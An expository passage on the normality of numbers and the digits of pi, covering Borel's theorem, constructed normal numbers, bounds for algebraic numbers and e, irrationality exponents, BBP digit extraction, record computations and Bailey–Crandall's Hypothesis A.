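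A number can be normal in one base and not in another, so the strongest property is normality in every base from 2 upwards. Containing every block of digits at least once is a weaker property than normality. The number 0.1020…9010001100…, formed by writing the whole numbers in order and following each with as many 0s as it has digits, has only the weaker property. Any block that starts with a non-zero digit is itself a whole number, and any block that starts with 0 occurs inside the whole number formed by putting a 1 in front of it. Every block therefore appears, but 55% of the digits are 0s.

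Simple normality would give a bettor the frequency of 7s among pi's digits, but a bet that two neighbouring digits are both 7 requires the frequencies of pairs. The popular claim that pi contains everyone's telephone number requires only that every finite block of digits appears somewhere. Nobody has proved any of these properties for pi.

### Why almost every number is normal

The French mathematician Émile Borel defined normality in a 1909 paper and showed in it that almost every number is normal in all bases at once (Stephan 2026, *The exponent 1/4 in three complexity bounds*). "Almost every" here means that the exceptions have total length zero, so we can cover them all with intervals whose combined length is as small as we like.

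The proof uses the fact that choosing a number at random between 0 and 1 amounts to rolling a fair ten-sided die for each decimal. The count of 7s in the first *N* decimals then has an average of *N*/10 and a variance of 0.09*N*. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, the share of 7s differs from 1/10 by more than ε for at most a fraction 0.09/(ε²*N*) of the numbers between 0 and 1. For a million decimals and an ε of one percentage point, this fraction is 0.0009. Therefore, for at least 99.91% of these numbers, 7s make up between 9% and 11% of the first million decimals.

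To get from a million decimals to the limit, we first check the share of 7s only when *N* is a perfect square, *m*². The proportion of numbers whose share strays from 1/10 by more than ε is then at most 0.09/(ε²*m*²), and these proportions have a finite sum over all *m*. The proportion that stray at any square beyond *M*² therefore shrinks to zero as *M* grows, so the numbers that stray at infinitely many squares have total length zero. Only 2*m* places lie between one square and the next, too few to move the share much when *m* is large. The same argument works for every other block, every base and every ε in the list 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each case adds a set of exceptions of length zero, and all the sets in such a list together still have length zero.

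Borel's theorem does not settle whether any named number is normal. A single point has length zero, so the theorem would hold whether or not pi was an exception. It would hold even if the exceptions included every number whose digits a computer program can print, because those numbers can be put in a list and so also have total length zero. The exceptions in base 10 include every number with no 7 among its decimals, and there are too many of those to list. A bettor who applied the figure of 99.91% to pi would be wrongly treating pi as a random draw from an interval.

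### Numbers constructed to be normal

In 1933 D. G. Champernowne proved that 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal in base 10. Bugeaud and Kim (2015), in *On the b-ary expansions of log(1+1/a) and e*, call it the first explicit example. In the stretch that lists all the *k*-digit numbers, the first digit of a number is never 0, but every later digit takes all ten values equally often. The share of 7s in the stretch is therefore 1/10 + 1/(90*k*), and the share of 0s is 1/10 − 1/(10*k*). The two-digit numbers, for instance, contain nineteen 7s and nine 0s among their 180 digits. Both shares approach 1/10 as *k* grows, because first digits make up a smaller fraction of the stretch.

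The frequencies of longer blocks even out for the same reason. A block of *m* digits can begin at any of the *k* places in a *k*-digit number. From *k* − *m* of these places, it fits inside the number without touching the first digit, and all *m*-digit blocks occur equally often there. From the other *m* places, it includes the first digit or runs into the next number. If *m* is fixed, the proportion of these other places, *m*/*k*, shrinks to zero as *k* grows. Stopping partway through a stretch doesn't change the limiting frequencies, because the later digits have by then gone through all their values many times.

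The digit frequencies in Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112..., even out slowly. Just after the number 1,999,999, about 12.9 million digits in, 1s make up 17% of all the digits so far. Their share then falls, but it is back up to 16% just after 19,999,999. Normality is a property of the limit and puts no restriction on any finite prefix, so a normal number stays normal even if its first googol digits are changed. Even a proof that pi is normal would therefore not establish how often 7 occurs in the first million places, or in any other finite stretch.

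In 1946 A. H. Copeland and Paul Erdős proved that 0.23571113171923…, which lists the primes, is also normal in base 10. *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2012) explains that their theorem covers any increasing list of whole numbers that, for every θ below 1, eventually has more than *N*<sup>θ</sup> members up to *N*. The primes qualify because there are about *N*/ln *N* of them up to *N*. The theorem holds because whole numbers with badly unbalanced digits are rare. For any given degree of imbalance, there are at most about *N*<sup>*c*</sup> of them up to *N*, for some *c* below 1, so a denser list must consist mostly of balanced numbers.

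R. G. Stoneham constructed normal numbers differently, as sums of fractions. One of them is the sum of 1/(3<sup>*k*</sup> × 2<sup>3<sup>*k*</sup></sup>) for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, or 1/24 + 1/4,608 + …. In binary it begins

0.000 010101 011100011100011100…

Places 4 to 9 hold 01 three times, the repeating bits of 1/3, and places 10 to 27 hold 011100 three times, the repeating bits of 4/9. In general, places 3<sup>*m*</sup> + 1 to 3<sup>*m*+1</sup> hold three full periods of a fraction whose denominator is 3<sup>*m*</sup>. Doubling that fraction and dropping the whole part shifts the expansion by one bit, and repeating this over a full period produces every fraction between 0 and 1 in lowest terms with that denominator. These fractions are spread evenly, so each block of bits appears about as often as any other block of the same length, and the frequencies get closer as *m* grows.

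This number is normal in base 2 but not in base 6. In base 6, the sum of its first *m* terms ends by place 3<sup>*m*</sup>, because 6<sup>3<sup>*m*</sup></sup> is a multiple of each of their denominators. The next term is so small that its first non-zero digit comes at about place 1.16 × 3<sup>*m*</sup>, so the places in between hold 0s. If 0s made up a sixth of the first 3<sup>*m*</sup> places, they would make up 28% of the first 1.16 × 3<sup>*m*</sup>, so their share never settles at a sixth.

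Wolfgang Schmidt proved in 1960 that whether normality in one base implies normality in another depends on how the bases are related. If both are powers of the same whole number, as with 2 and 16 or 10 and 100, a number that is normal in one is normal in the other. For any other pair of bases, uncountably many numbers are normal in the first but not in the second. A proof that pi is normal in binary would therefore also show that it is normal in base 16, but it would not settle whether pi is normal in base 10, the base of the digits on which Savage's bettor risks money.

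Some numbers are normal in every base. Wacław Sierpiński specified one in 1917, and in 2002 Verónica Becher and Santiago Figueira described one that a computer can calculate. But people designed all these numbers to be normal. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) contrasts "artificially constructed" constants with "naturally occurring" ones such as pi and e, whose normality is still a major open problem.

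### The square root of 2

The square root of 2 is an algebraic number, meaning it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, in this case *x*² = 2. In a 1950 note on its decimal digits, Borel wrote that one of the most important problems facing mathematicians was whether such digits obey all the laws that hold for digits chosen at random. Mathematicians now expect every irrational algebraic number to be normal in every base. Nobody has proved this for any such number in any base, and according to Bailey and colleagues, mathematicians do not even know whether half the bits of √2 are 0s.

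The equation *x*² = 2 is of limited help in deciding whether the square root of 2 is normal. Multiplying a normal number by a positive fraction, or adding a fraction to it, leaves it normal, so pi is normal in base 10 exactly when pi/4 is. But *Digit Mixing under Polynomial Maps* (2026) shows that a polynomial in *x* can be normal even when *x* is not, so the digits of a square can look quite different from those of its root.

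The equation does show that the 1s in the binary expansion of √2 cannot be too rare. In 2004 David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Richard Crandall and Carl Pomerance proved that the first *N* bits contain at least about √*N* of them. The idea is to write √2 as a sum of terms 2<sup>−*a*</sup>, one for each place *a* that holds a 1, and then square the sum. The square is the sum of the terms 2<sup>−(*a*+*b*)</sup>, one for each ordered pair of 1s, and must equal 2.

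For any place *R*, the terms with *a* + *b* no greater than *R* add up to a whole multiple of 2<sup>−*R*</sup>. Since 2 is also such a multiple, the remaining terms must add up to one as well. Their sum is positive because √2 has infinitely many 1s, so it is at least 2<sup>−*R*</sup>. A pair with *a* + *b* = *n* supplies half of the amount needed at place *n* − 1, a quarter at place *n* − 2, and so on, for a total of at most one place's worth. Supplying *N* places therefore takes about *N* pairs. Since *k* 1s form only *k*² ordered pairs, *k* must be at least about √*N*.

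For the first trillion bits of √2, this bound is about a million 1s, whereas we would expect about 500 billion if √2 is normal. Vandehey (2017), in *On the binary digits of √2*, raised the bound to about √(2*N*), or 1.41 million for a trillion bits, and to about 1.48√*N* for infinitely many *N*. The 2004 theorem also covers other algebraic numbers, but its bound gets weaker as the degree of the equation rises. For the cube root of 2, the guaranteed number of 1s is of order *N*<sup>1/3</sup>. A bound of the same kind holds for the 0s of √2, because they are the 1s of 2 − √2, which also solves a quadratic equation.

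Other theorems concern *p*(*n*), the number of different blocks of *n* digits that occur in an expansion. A number that is normal in base 10 contains every possible block of *n* digits, so *p*(*n*) is 10<sup>*n*</sup>. Marston Morse and Gustav Hedlund proved in 1938 that *p*(*n*) is at least *n* + 1 for any irrational number. If *p*(*n* + 1) were equal to *p*(*n*), each block of *n* digits would have only one possible next digit. The expansion would eventually repeat, and the number would be a fraction. So for an irrational number, *p*(*n*) must grow by at least one each time *n* increases by one.

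Progress beyond *n* + 1 for algebraic numbers has been slow. In 1997 Sébastien Ferenczi and Christian Mauduit showed that *p*(*n*) − *n* grows without limit. In 2007 Boris Adamczewski and Yann Bugeaud proved that *p*(*n*)/*n* does too, so for large enough *n*, √2 has more than 1,000*n* different blocks of length *n*, and the same holds for any other fixed multiple of *n*. This answered a question Alan Cobham had raised in 1968 about machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states. If such a machine reads the digits of a position and prints the digit of the expansion at that position, the sequence it produces has at most a fixed multiple of *n* different blocks of length *n*. Therefore no machine of this kind can produce the digits of √2.

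The proof relies on the link between repetition and good approximation by fractions. If an expansion has few different blocks, long blocks must soon recur. Suppose *s* digits are followed by another block of *s* digits written four times in a row. The number then agrees to 5*s* places with a repeating decimal, which is a fraction with a denominator *q* of about 10<sup>2*s*</sup>, so the error is about *q*<sup>−2.5</sup>. Klaus Roth proved in 1955 that an irrational algebraic number has only finitely many approximations this good, and that the same holds for any fixed exponent below −2. Adamczewski and Bugeaud used a higher-dimensional relative of Roth's theorem, the Subspace Theorem, which also excludes weaker repetitions.

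In October 2026 Stephan proved a sharper bound, with a version of the proof checked by computer in the proof language Lean. For any irrational algebraic number and any η below 1/4, *p*(*n*), the number of different *n*-digit blocks in the number's expansion, exceeds every fixed multiple of *n*(log *n*)<sup>η</sup> for infinitely many *n*. The previous limit on η, from a 2008 paper by Bugeaud and Jan-Hendrik Evertse, was 1/11. When *n* is one million, *n*(log *n*)<sup>1/4</sup> is about 1.9 million, while a normal number has 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> different blocks of that length.

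### e and pi

The theorems about algebraic numbers do not apply to e and pi, which solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Because pi is irrational, its decimals never settle into a repeating cycle, so at least two of the ten digits must occur infinitely often. No one has proved that any particular digit, such as 7, does so. As far as anyone has proved, the decimals of pi might consist entirely of 0s and 1s from some point on. The digits computed so far show no sign of this, but a finite number of digits cannot rule it out.

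Slightly more is known in binary. Both bits must occur infinitely often, and so must the pairs 01 and 10. At least one of 00 and 11 must also occur infinitely often, because otherwise the expansion would end in 010101… and the number would be rational.

More follows from how well fractions can approximate a number. The irrationality exponent of *x* is the least upper bound of the values ν for which infinitely many fractions *p*/*q* lie within *q*<sup>−ν</sup> of *x*. It is at least 2 for every irrational number and exactly 2 for almost all of them. Individual fractions can be closer than an exponent of 2 suggests. For example, 355/113 differs from pi by about 113<sup>−3.2</sup>, but no finite set of fractions affects the exponent.

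The irrationality exponent of e has long been known to be 2. Bugeaud and Kim used this in 2015 to show that for long blocks *p*(*n*) is at least about 9*n*/8 in every base, the first real advance on the digits of e in this respect. Their argument, like the one for algebraic numbers, uses the fact that an expansion with too few different blocks contains very long repetitions, which push the exponent above 2, as Bugeaud, Kaneko and Kim explain in *On the irrationality exponent of real numbers with low complexity expansion* (2025). In *On the b-ary expansion of a real number* (2025), Bugeaud and Kim raised the bound to 8*n*/7 for every number with exponent 2, and to about 1.207*n* for infinitely many *n*.

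This method could not be applied to pi while the best upper bound on pi's irrationality exponent was about 7.1, because the method needs an exponent below 2.324. In a preprint dated 24 September 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 2, so pi is typical in this respect, as Cook (2026) notes in *Irrationality exponent of π*. Combined with the theorem of Bugeaud and Kim, the result implies that in every base, pi has at least about 8*n*/7 different blocks of length *n* when *n* is large. For blocks of a thousand digits, 8*n*/7 is about 1,143, compared with the 1,001 that irrationality guarantees and the 10<sup>1,000</sup> that normality requires.

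Results for other numbers followed within weeks. Liu, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Irrationality exponents of logarithms of positive rational numbers*, devised a strategy to extend the proof to the natural logarithm of every positive fraction except 1, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied the detailed argument. The bound of 8*n*/7 therefore also applies to log 2. Chudnovsky (2026), in *Irrationality exponents of logarithmic numbers*, added further families, including pi divided by the square root of any positive fraction.

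The exponent also limits how long a run of one digit in pi can be. If the *m* digits after the *n*th decimal place are all 0, then pi lies within 10<sup>−(*n*+*m*)</sup> of a fraction with denominator 10<sup>*n*</sup>. If the exponent is 2, then *m* is less than 1.01*n* with finitely many exceptions, and the same holds for any other multiple of *n* above 1. The exponent alone does not show where the exceptions stop. *A family of integrals for π with the symmetry z↦2/z* (Moor and Rieck, 2026) proves a weaker bound that has no exceptions, which is that every fraction *a*/*b* with *b* at least 2 differs from pi by more than *b*<sup>−6.0455</sup>. A run of 0s that starts just after the googolth decimal must therefore be shorter than 5.05 googol digits. Kurt Mahler's 1953 bound had allowed 41 googol. In a random sequence of digits, the probability that even 20 zeros in a row start at a chosen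 place is 10<sup>−20</sup>.

Knowing a number's exponent is not enough to prove that the number is normal. Bugeaud and Kim discuss the number whose binary expansion has 1s only at places 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its exponent is also 2, yet only 39 of its first trillion bits are 1s, and the share of 1s tends to zero. A proof that half the bits of pi are 1s would have to use some property of pi that this number lacks.

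The main questions about normality remain open, although other old problems have been solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, in what Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call perhaps the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. About two weeks later, Stephan still described the normality of algebraic numbers as "far out of reach". In August, *Can π generate itself?* (2026) had listed the normality of pi among the outstanding problems of number theory. Bailey and Crandall showed that pi is normal in base 2 if a conjecture they named Hypothesis A is true. The conjecture grew out of formulas that compute a distant digit of pi directly.

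## Computing a distant digit and what it costs

A bettor can find a distant digit of pi by computing every digit up to it, or by digit extraction, which computes the digit at a chosen position without computing or storing the earlier ones. The two methods need very different amounts of storage, and extraction works much better in some bases than in others. With either method, a digit ten times further out takes at least ten times as long.

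### Computing the whole prefix

The current record run used a series that the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in 1988:

π = 426,880√10,005 ÷ Σ<sub>*k*≥0</sub> (−1)<sup>*k*</sup> (6*k*)! (13,591,409 + 545,140,134*k*) / ((3*k*)! (*k*!)<sup>3</sup> 640,320<sup>3*k*</sup>)

Here *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, and Σ means adding the terms for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The *k* = 0 term alone gives pi correctly to 13 decimals. From each term to the next, the factorials grow by a factor of nearly 1,728 and the power of 640,320 in the denominator by about 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, so each further term adds about 14 correct decimals.

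The program merges neighbouring terms into single fractions, then merges those fractions, until one fraction with an enormous numerator and denominator remains. Adding trillions of terms one by one, each to trillions of places, would take far too long. A division, a square root and a multiplication then give pi. Most of the work is multiplying very long whole numbers, which fast methods do in a time only slightly more than proportional to the numbers' length.

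The time needed to compute *n* digits of pi is proportional to *n*(log *n*)<sup>3</sup>, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site. According to Yee's web page for *y-cruncher*, the program behind the recent records, a desktop computer with an AMD Ryzen 9 7950X processor takes 16.8 seconds to compute a billion decimals and 219 seconds, about 13 times as long, to compute ten billion.

In November 2025 the technology site StorageReview finished computing 314 trillion decimals of pi, after about 110 days on a single server. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirmed the record in June 2026, and it still stood when Yee updated his list on 25 October. The records for the other two constants are 35 trillion decimals for e, which Jordan Ranous computed in December 2023, and 28 trillion for the square root of 2, which Teck Por Lim computed in June 2025.

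The log of the pi run, StorageReview's *Benchmark Validation File* (2025), lists how long each stage took. The program merged 22.1 trillion terms in 95 days, and the last round of merging took nearly 22 of those days. The division took three days, the square root two, and the multiplication a little over one. The program then had pi in base 16 and took another five and a half days to convert the digits to base 10.

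Storage is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The server had 1.5 terabytes of memory, but at its peak the run needed about 1,600 terabytes, or five bytes for every decimal of pi it computed. The program therefore kept its numbers on solid-state drives. Over the whole run, it read 148,000 terabytes from the drives and wrote 127,000 terabytes to them.

Reaching the 314 trillionth decimal took 4,305 kilowatt-hours of electricity by StorageReview's measurement, which cost $517 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a bettor gives a ticket a one in ten chance of winning and can buy it for a tenth of the prize, knowing the digit before deciding whether to buy is worth 9% of the prize. With a prize of about $5,700, that would cover the electricity but not the server and its forty drives.

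### A formula for single digits

*History of the formulas and algorithms for pi* (2008) reports that the brothers Jonathan and Peter Borwein claimed in 1989 that computing one binary digit of pi could not be easier than computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe noticed that a well-known series for the natural logarithm of 2 gives its distant binary digits directly:

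log 2 = 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 2<sup>2</sup>) + 1/(3 × 2<sup>3</sup>) + …

Multiplying a number by 2<sup>*d*</sup> moves its binary point *d* places to the right. The bits of log 2 after the first *d* are therefore the bits of {2<sup>*d*</sup> log 2}, where {*x*} means the fractional part of *x*. After the multiplication, the *n*th term of the series is 2<sup>*d*−*n*</sup>/*n*. When *n* is at most *d*, this is a whole number divided by *n*, and only the remainder affects the fractional part. For example, 64/5 is 12 and 4/5, so we can replace it with 4/5. The terms with *n* greater than *d* shrink so fast that we need only the first few.

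Plouffe then searched for a series of the same kind for pi. As Bailey (2006), in *The BBP Algorithm for Pi*, recounts, he used a program of Bailey's that ran PSLQ, an algorithm for finding whole-number relations among given numbers. The search produced the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula:

π = Σ<sub>*k*≥0</sub> (1/16<sup>*k*</sup>) × [4/(8*k* + 1) − 2/(8*k* + 4) − 1/(8*k* + 5) − 1/(8*k* + 6)]

The first term is 3.1333, the first two add up to 3.1414 and the first three to 3.14159.

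Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1996), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, proved the formula with a short piece of calculus. Since 1/(1 − *x*<sup>8</sup>) equals 1 + *x*<sup>8</sup> + *x*<sup>16</sup> + …, each of the four fractions in the brackets, summed over *k*, is an integral from 0 to 1/√2. The substitution *y* = √2*x* combines the four into the integral from 0 to 1 of

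16(*y* − 1) / ((*y*<sup>2</sup> − 2)(*y*<sup>2</sup> − 2*y* + 2)) = 4*y*/(*y*<sup>2</sup> − 2) − (4*y* − 8)/(*y*<sup>2</sup> − 2*y* + 2)

The integral of 4*y*/(*y*<sup>2</sup> − 2) is −2 log 2 and the rest of the integral is 2 log 2 + π, so the total is π.

The powers of 16 in the formula give access to pi's digits in base 16, or hexadecimal. This base uses the digits 0 to 9 and then A to F for ten to fifteen, and each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits. Let S<sub>*j*</sub> be the sum of 1/(16<sup>*k*</sup>(8*k* + *j*)) over all *k* from 0 upwards. The formula then becomes π = 4S<sub>1</sub> − 2S<sub>4</sub> − S<sub>5</sub> − S<sub>6</sub>. Multiplying by 16<sup>*d*</sup> and keeping the fractional part gives

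{16<sup>*d*</sup>π} = {4{16<sup>*d*</sup>S<sub>1</sub>} − 2{16<sup>*d*</sup>S<sub>4</sub>} − {16<sup>*d*</sup>S<sub>5</sub>} − {16<sup>*d*</sup>S<sub>6</sub>}}

Taking the inner fractional parts early does not change the result. For example, dropping a whole number from 16<sup>*d*</sup>S<sub>1</sub> changes four times that quantity by a whole number, which the outer braces remove.

### The fourth hexadecimal digit

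Setting *d* = 3 gives the digits that follow the first three. For *k* from 0 to 3, each term of 16<sup>3</sup>S<sub>*j*</sub> is 16<sup>3−*k*</sup>/(8*k* + *j*), and we replace the numerator with its remainder on division by the denominator. For example, the *k* = 1 term of S<sub>5</sub> is 256/13, which becomes 9/13 because 256 = 19 × 13 + 9. The terms from *k* = 4 onwards are already small, and the table gives their total.

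| Sum | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Later terms | Fractional part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16<sup>3</sup>S<sub>1</sub> | 0/1 | 4/9 | 16/17 | 1/25 | 0.0020 | 0.4276 |
| 16<sup>3</sup>S<sub>4</sub> | 0/4 | 4/12 | 16/20 | 1/28 | 0.0018 | 0.1709 |
| 16<sup>3</sup>S<sub>5</sub> | 1/5 | 9/13 | 16/21 | 1/29 | 0.0018 | 0.6905 |
| 16<sup>3</sup>S<sub>6</sub> | 4/6 | 4/14 | 16/22 | 1/30 | 0.0017 | 0.7147 |

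Combining the last column gives 4 × 0.4276 − 2 × 0.1709 − 0.6905 − 0.7147, which is about −0.0365. Adding 1 brings it between 0 and 1, so {16<sup>3</sup>π} is about 0.9635. Multiplying by 16 gives about 15.416, so the fourth hexadecimal digit after the point is fifteen, or F. Multiplying the remaining 0.416 by 16 gives about 6.7, so the next digit is 6. Both digits match the base-16 expansion of pi, which begins 3.243F6A88.

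For a distant digit, the powers of 16 are too large to write out. If *d* is a billion, 16<sup>*d*</sup> has about 1.2 billion decimal digits. But the calculation needs only the remainders, and modular exponentiation finds these without forming the large power. It squares repeatedly and reduces the result to a remainder after every step.

Suppose we want the remainder of 16<sup>20</sup>, a 25-digit number, on division by 13. The remainder of 16 is 3. Squaring gives 9 for 16<sup>2</sup>. Squaring again gives 81, which leaves 3 for 16<sup>4</sup>. Two more squarings give 9 for 16<sup>8</sup> and 3 for 16<sup>16</sup>. Since 20 is 16 + 4, we multiply the remainders for 16<sup>16</sup> and 16<sup>4</sup> to get 3 × 3 = 9. This took five multiplications, and no number was larger than 81. An exponent of a billion would take fewer than 60 multiplications.

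The remainders must be exact, but the divisions and additions can use ordinary rounded arithmetic. Bailey says standard 64-bit arithmetic usually gives at least nine correct hexadecimal digits from the chosen position, as long as *d* is not too large. To check them, a person can repeat the calculation one place earlier, which changes all the arithmetic, and see whether the overlapping digits match. If the result were something like 0.9999999999, a tiny rounding error could turn a row of Fs into a row of 0s, but Bailey and his coauthors say this does not happen in practice.

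### Little memory, but no less time

Computing the *n*th hexadecimal digit this way takes about *n* terms for each of the four sums. Each term needs a number of multiplications proportional to log *n*, on numbers whose length is also proportional to log *n*. With schoolbook multiplication, the total time is proportional to *n*(log *n*)<sup>3</sup>, the same as The Aperiodical's figure for computing all of the first *n* digits. In 1996 Bailey and colleagues noted that for very large *n* their method was slightly slower than the fastest way of computing all the digits up to the *n*th.

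They also called that comparison "totally misleading", because extraction has large practical advantages. It needs no special software for long numbers and almost no memory, so it avoids moving huge amounts of data to and from the drives. The terms are also independent, so thousands of machines can each add up a share of them. In 2006 Bailey's desktop computer took 51 seconds to reach the ten millionth hexadecimal digit.

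These advantages have let people compute single digits far beyond the end of any full expansion. In 1997 Fabrice Bellard found a variant of the formula that is about 43% faster and used it to compute the trillionth bit with 20 workstations in 12 days. In September 2000 Colin Percival found that the quadrillionth bit is 0, using 1,734 machines in 56 countries and 250 years of processor time. *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of Pi is 0!* (Sze, 2010) reports a computation twice as far out.

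The farthest digit computed so far appears to be the 100 quadrillionth hexadecimal digit, which Takahashi (2016) found to be A. He used Bellard's formula on 512 nodes of a supercomputer for 13 days, and checked the result with a second computation that started one place earlier. The digit is about 380 times further out than the last hexadecimal digit of StorageReview's run, and its four bits are at about binary place 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

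The googolth digit is still far out of reach. The time needed to compute a digit is nearly proportional to its position, so it grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write that position. Adding one 0 to the ten-digit position 1,000,000,000 makes it ten times as distant and the computation slightly more than ten times as long. The googolth position takes only 101 digits to write, but the formula would need about 10<sup>100</sup> terms to reach it. A machine that handled 10<sup>18</sup> terms a second would take about 10<sup>82</sup> seconds, whereas the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old.

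Nobody has proved that finding the digit must take this long. Bailey and his coauthors thought in 1996 that computing one digit might take about as much work as computing every digit up to it, but that this was "probably very hard to prove". A bettor could also profit without an exact answer. A quick method that named the right decimal digit 11% of the time would make money on average from bets that cost 10 cents and pay $1. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which concerns reasoners with limited computing time, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write that they know of no answer to whether anyone can guess the *n*th digit of pi better than chance in less than order-*n* time. How this ignorance should affect a reasoner's credence depends on how much computing the reasoner can do.

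### How one formula checks the other

A run that lasts for months on hundreds of processors can easily go wrong, so y-cruncher's rules for records normally require two complete computations with different formulas. For the 28 trillion decimal places of √2, Lim's computation took 19.4 days and the check took another 19.0.

For pi, digit extraction can replace the second computation. The record-setter uses the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula to compute a few hexadecimal digits at the end of the computed expansion and compares them with those from the main run. Linus Media Group announced a record of 300 trillion decimals in May 2025. The main run took 225 days, and the check took 6.14 hours.

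Checking a few digits at the end gives strong evidence that the trillions before them are correct. The last steps of the main run divide and multiply numbers as long as the whole expansion, so an earlier error would almost certainly change the final digits too. If a faulty run were equally likely to end in any digits, eight hexadecimal digits would match by chance in about one of every 4 billion such runs. The program separately tests the last multiplication and the conversion to base 10, where a mistake might not show up in the hexadecimal digits.

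Peter Trueb computed 22.4 trillion decimals of pi in 2016. He writes on pi2e.ch that he learned during a conference talk that his hexadecimal digits were ready, and that he then lost interest in the talk because a mismatch with the digits from Bellard's formula would have meant he had wasted three months.

### Decimal digits are harder

A person who holds a ticket on a distant hexadecimal digit can compute that digit in a few hours. Savage's bettor, whose ticket is on a decimal digit, cannot extract some hexadecimal digits and convert them, because the hexadecimal digits from about place *n*/4 to place 0.83*n* all affect the *n*th decimal. For the 314 trillionth decimal, that is more than 180 trillion digits.

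The same method would work in base 10 if pi had a suitable series in powers of 1/10. The natural logarithm of 9/10 has such a series, −(1/10 + 1/(2 × 10<sup>2</sup>) + 1/(3 × 10<sup>3</sup>) + …), and Bailey and his coauthors used it to compute the logarithm's ten billionth decimal digit. They searched by computer for formulas for pi in bases up to 128 and found none in base 10. They also asked whether e or √2 allows this kind of extraction in any base.

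In 1706 John Machin showed that π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), and many later formulas for pi also combine arctangents. The arctangents of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on have series in powers of 1/10, so a formula that used only these would make decimal digits easy to extract. In 2004 David Borwein, Jonathan Borwein and William Galway proved that no finite sum of such arctangents, each multiplied by a fraction, equals pi. *Sagan numbers* (2012) points out that a completely different approach might still reach distant digits quickly in other bases. Zudilin (2024), in *A BBP-style computation for π in base 5*, offers a scheme for base 5 but presents it as a joke.

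Slower methods exist for decimal digits. In 1996 Plouffe published one that uses a series whose denominators have only small prime factors. It splits each fraction into parts, each with a power of a single prime as its denominator, as in 1/6 = 1/2 − 1/3, and applies modular exponentiation to each part. The method needs little memory, but its running time grows roughly as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Bellard reduced this to about *n*<sup>2</sup> in 1997.

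For the 87,653rd decimal, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 7.7 billion, a manageable number of steps. For the 314 trillionth, it is about 10<sup>29</sup>, and a machine performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need more than 3,000 years. For a decimal that far out, it is faster to compute the whole prefix.

### Hypothesis A

The formula for extracting digits also suggests a way to prove that pi is normal. Write *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>3</sub> and so on for the successive brackets in the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula, so that *r*<sub>1</sub> is 4/1 − 2/4 − 1/5 − 1/6. Start with *x*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and repeat the rule

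*x*<sub>*n*</sub> = {16*x*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *r*<sub>*n*</sub>}

Each step multiplies the last value by 16, adds the next bracket and drops the whole part. The first four values are 0.1333, 0.2628, 0.2464 and 0.9627. Multiplying each by 16 and rounding down gives 2, 4, 3 and 15, the first four hexadecimal digits of pi after the point. The value 0.9627 is slightly below the exact 0.9635 because it omits the later terms of the series. The omitted part shrinks roughly as 1/(64*n*<sup>2</sup>), so *x*<sub>*n*</sub> gets closer to {16<sup>*n*−1</sup>π} as *n* grows. For log 2 the rule is simpler, *x*<sub>*n*</sub> = {2*x*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + 1/*n*}, and the sequence begins 0, 1/2, 1/3, 11/12.

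In *On the Random Character of Fundamental Constant Expansions* (2001), Bailey and Crandall stated a general conjecture about such sequences, called Hypothesis A. It covers every sequence of the form *x*<sub>*n*</sub> = {*bx*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *r*<sub>*n*</sub>}, where *b* is a whole number of at least 2 and *r*<sub>*n*</sub> is one polynomial in *n* divided by another of higher degree, both with whole-number coefficients. According to the conjecture, each such sequence either closes in on a finite set of points or is equidistributed, meaning that the share of its terms in any stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 approaches the length of that stretch.

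The conjecture must include the case of a finite set of points because some of these sequences do approach such a set. The 1996 paper contains a series much like the one for pi, with denominators from 8*k* + 1 to 8*k* + 7, that adds up to exactly 0. The terms of its sequence approach 1, which is the same point as 0 when we keep only fractional parts.

Bailey and Crandall showed that a sequence closes in on finitely many points only if the number it comes from is rational. Pi is irrational, so Hypothesis A would make its sequence equidistributed. {16<sup>*n*</sup>π} would then be equidistributed too, because the gap between the two sequences shrinks to zero. The digit after the first *n* is an F exactly when {16<sup>*n*</sup>π} is at least 15/16, so F would have a limiting frequency of 1/16. The next two digits are F6 exactly when the value lies between 246/256 and 247/256, as 0.9635 does,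 so F6 would have a limiting frequency of 1/256.

Each longer block of digits also corresponds to a subinterval, so pi would be normal in base 16 and therefore in base 2, though not necessarily in base 10. The same argument would make log 2, which is also irrational, normal in base 2.

Bailey stressed at the time that this was not a proof of normality. Paul Preuss of Berkeley Lab, where Bailey worked, reported that Bailey described it as translating an unapproachable problem into a more tractable one about chaotic processes. Other prominent mathematicians feared that Hypothesis A might itself be too hard to prove.

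One of Stoneham's normal numbers, 1/24 + 1/4,608 + …, is the sum of the terms of the series for log 2 in which *n* is 3, 9, 27 or a higher power of 3. Its sequence follows the same rule as that of log 2, except that it adds 1/*n* only at those places. The proof that the number is normal in base 2 relies on the long gaps between these additions, where the rule only doubles. The sequence for log 2 has no such gaps, so this proof does not work for it.

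In *Random Generators and Normal Numbers*, Bailey and Crandall extended this kind of proof to uncountably many numbers, but not to log 2. The sequence for log 2 adds a new fraction at every step, so the denominator changes before the doubling can run through the fractions that share it.

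## Statistical tests on trillions of digits

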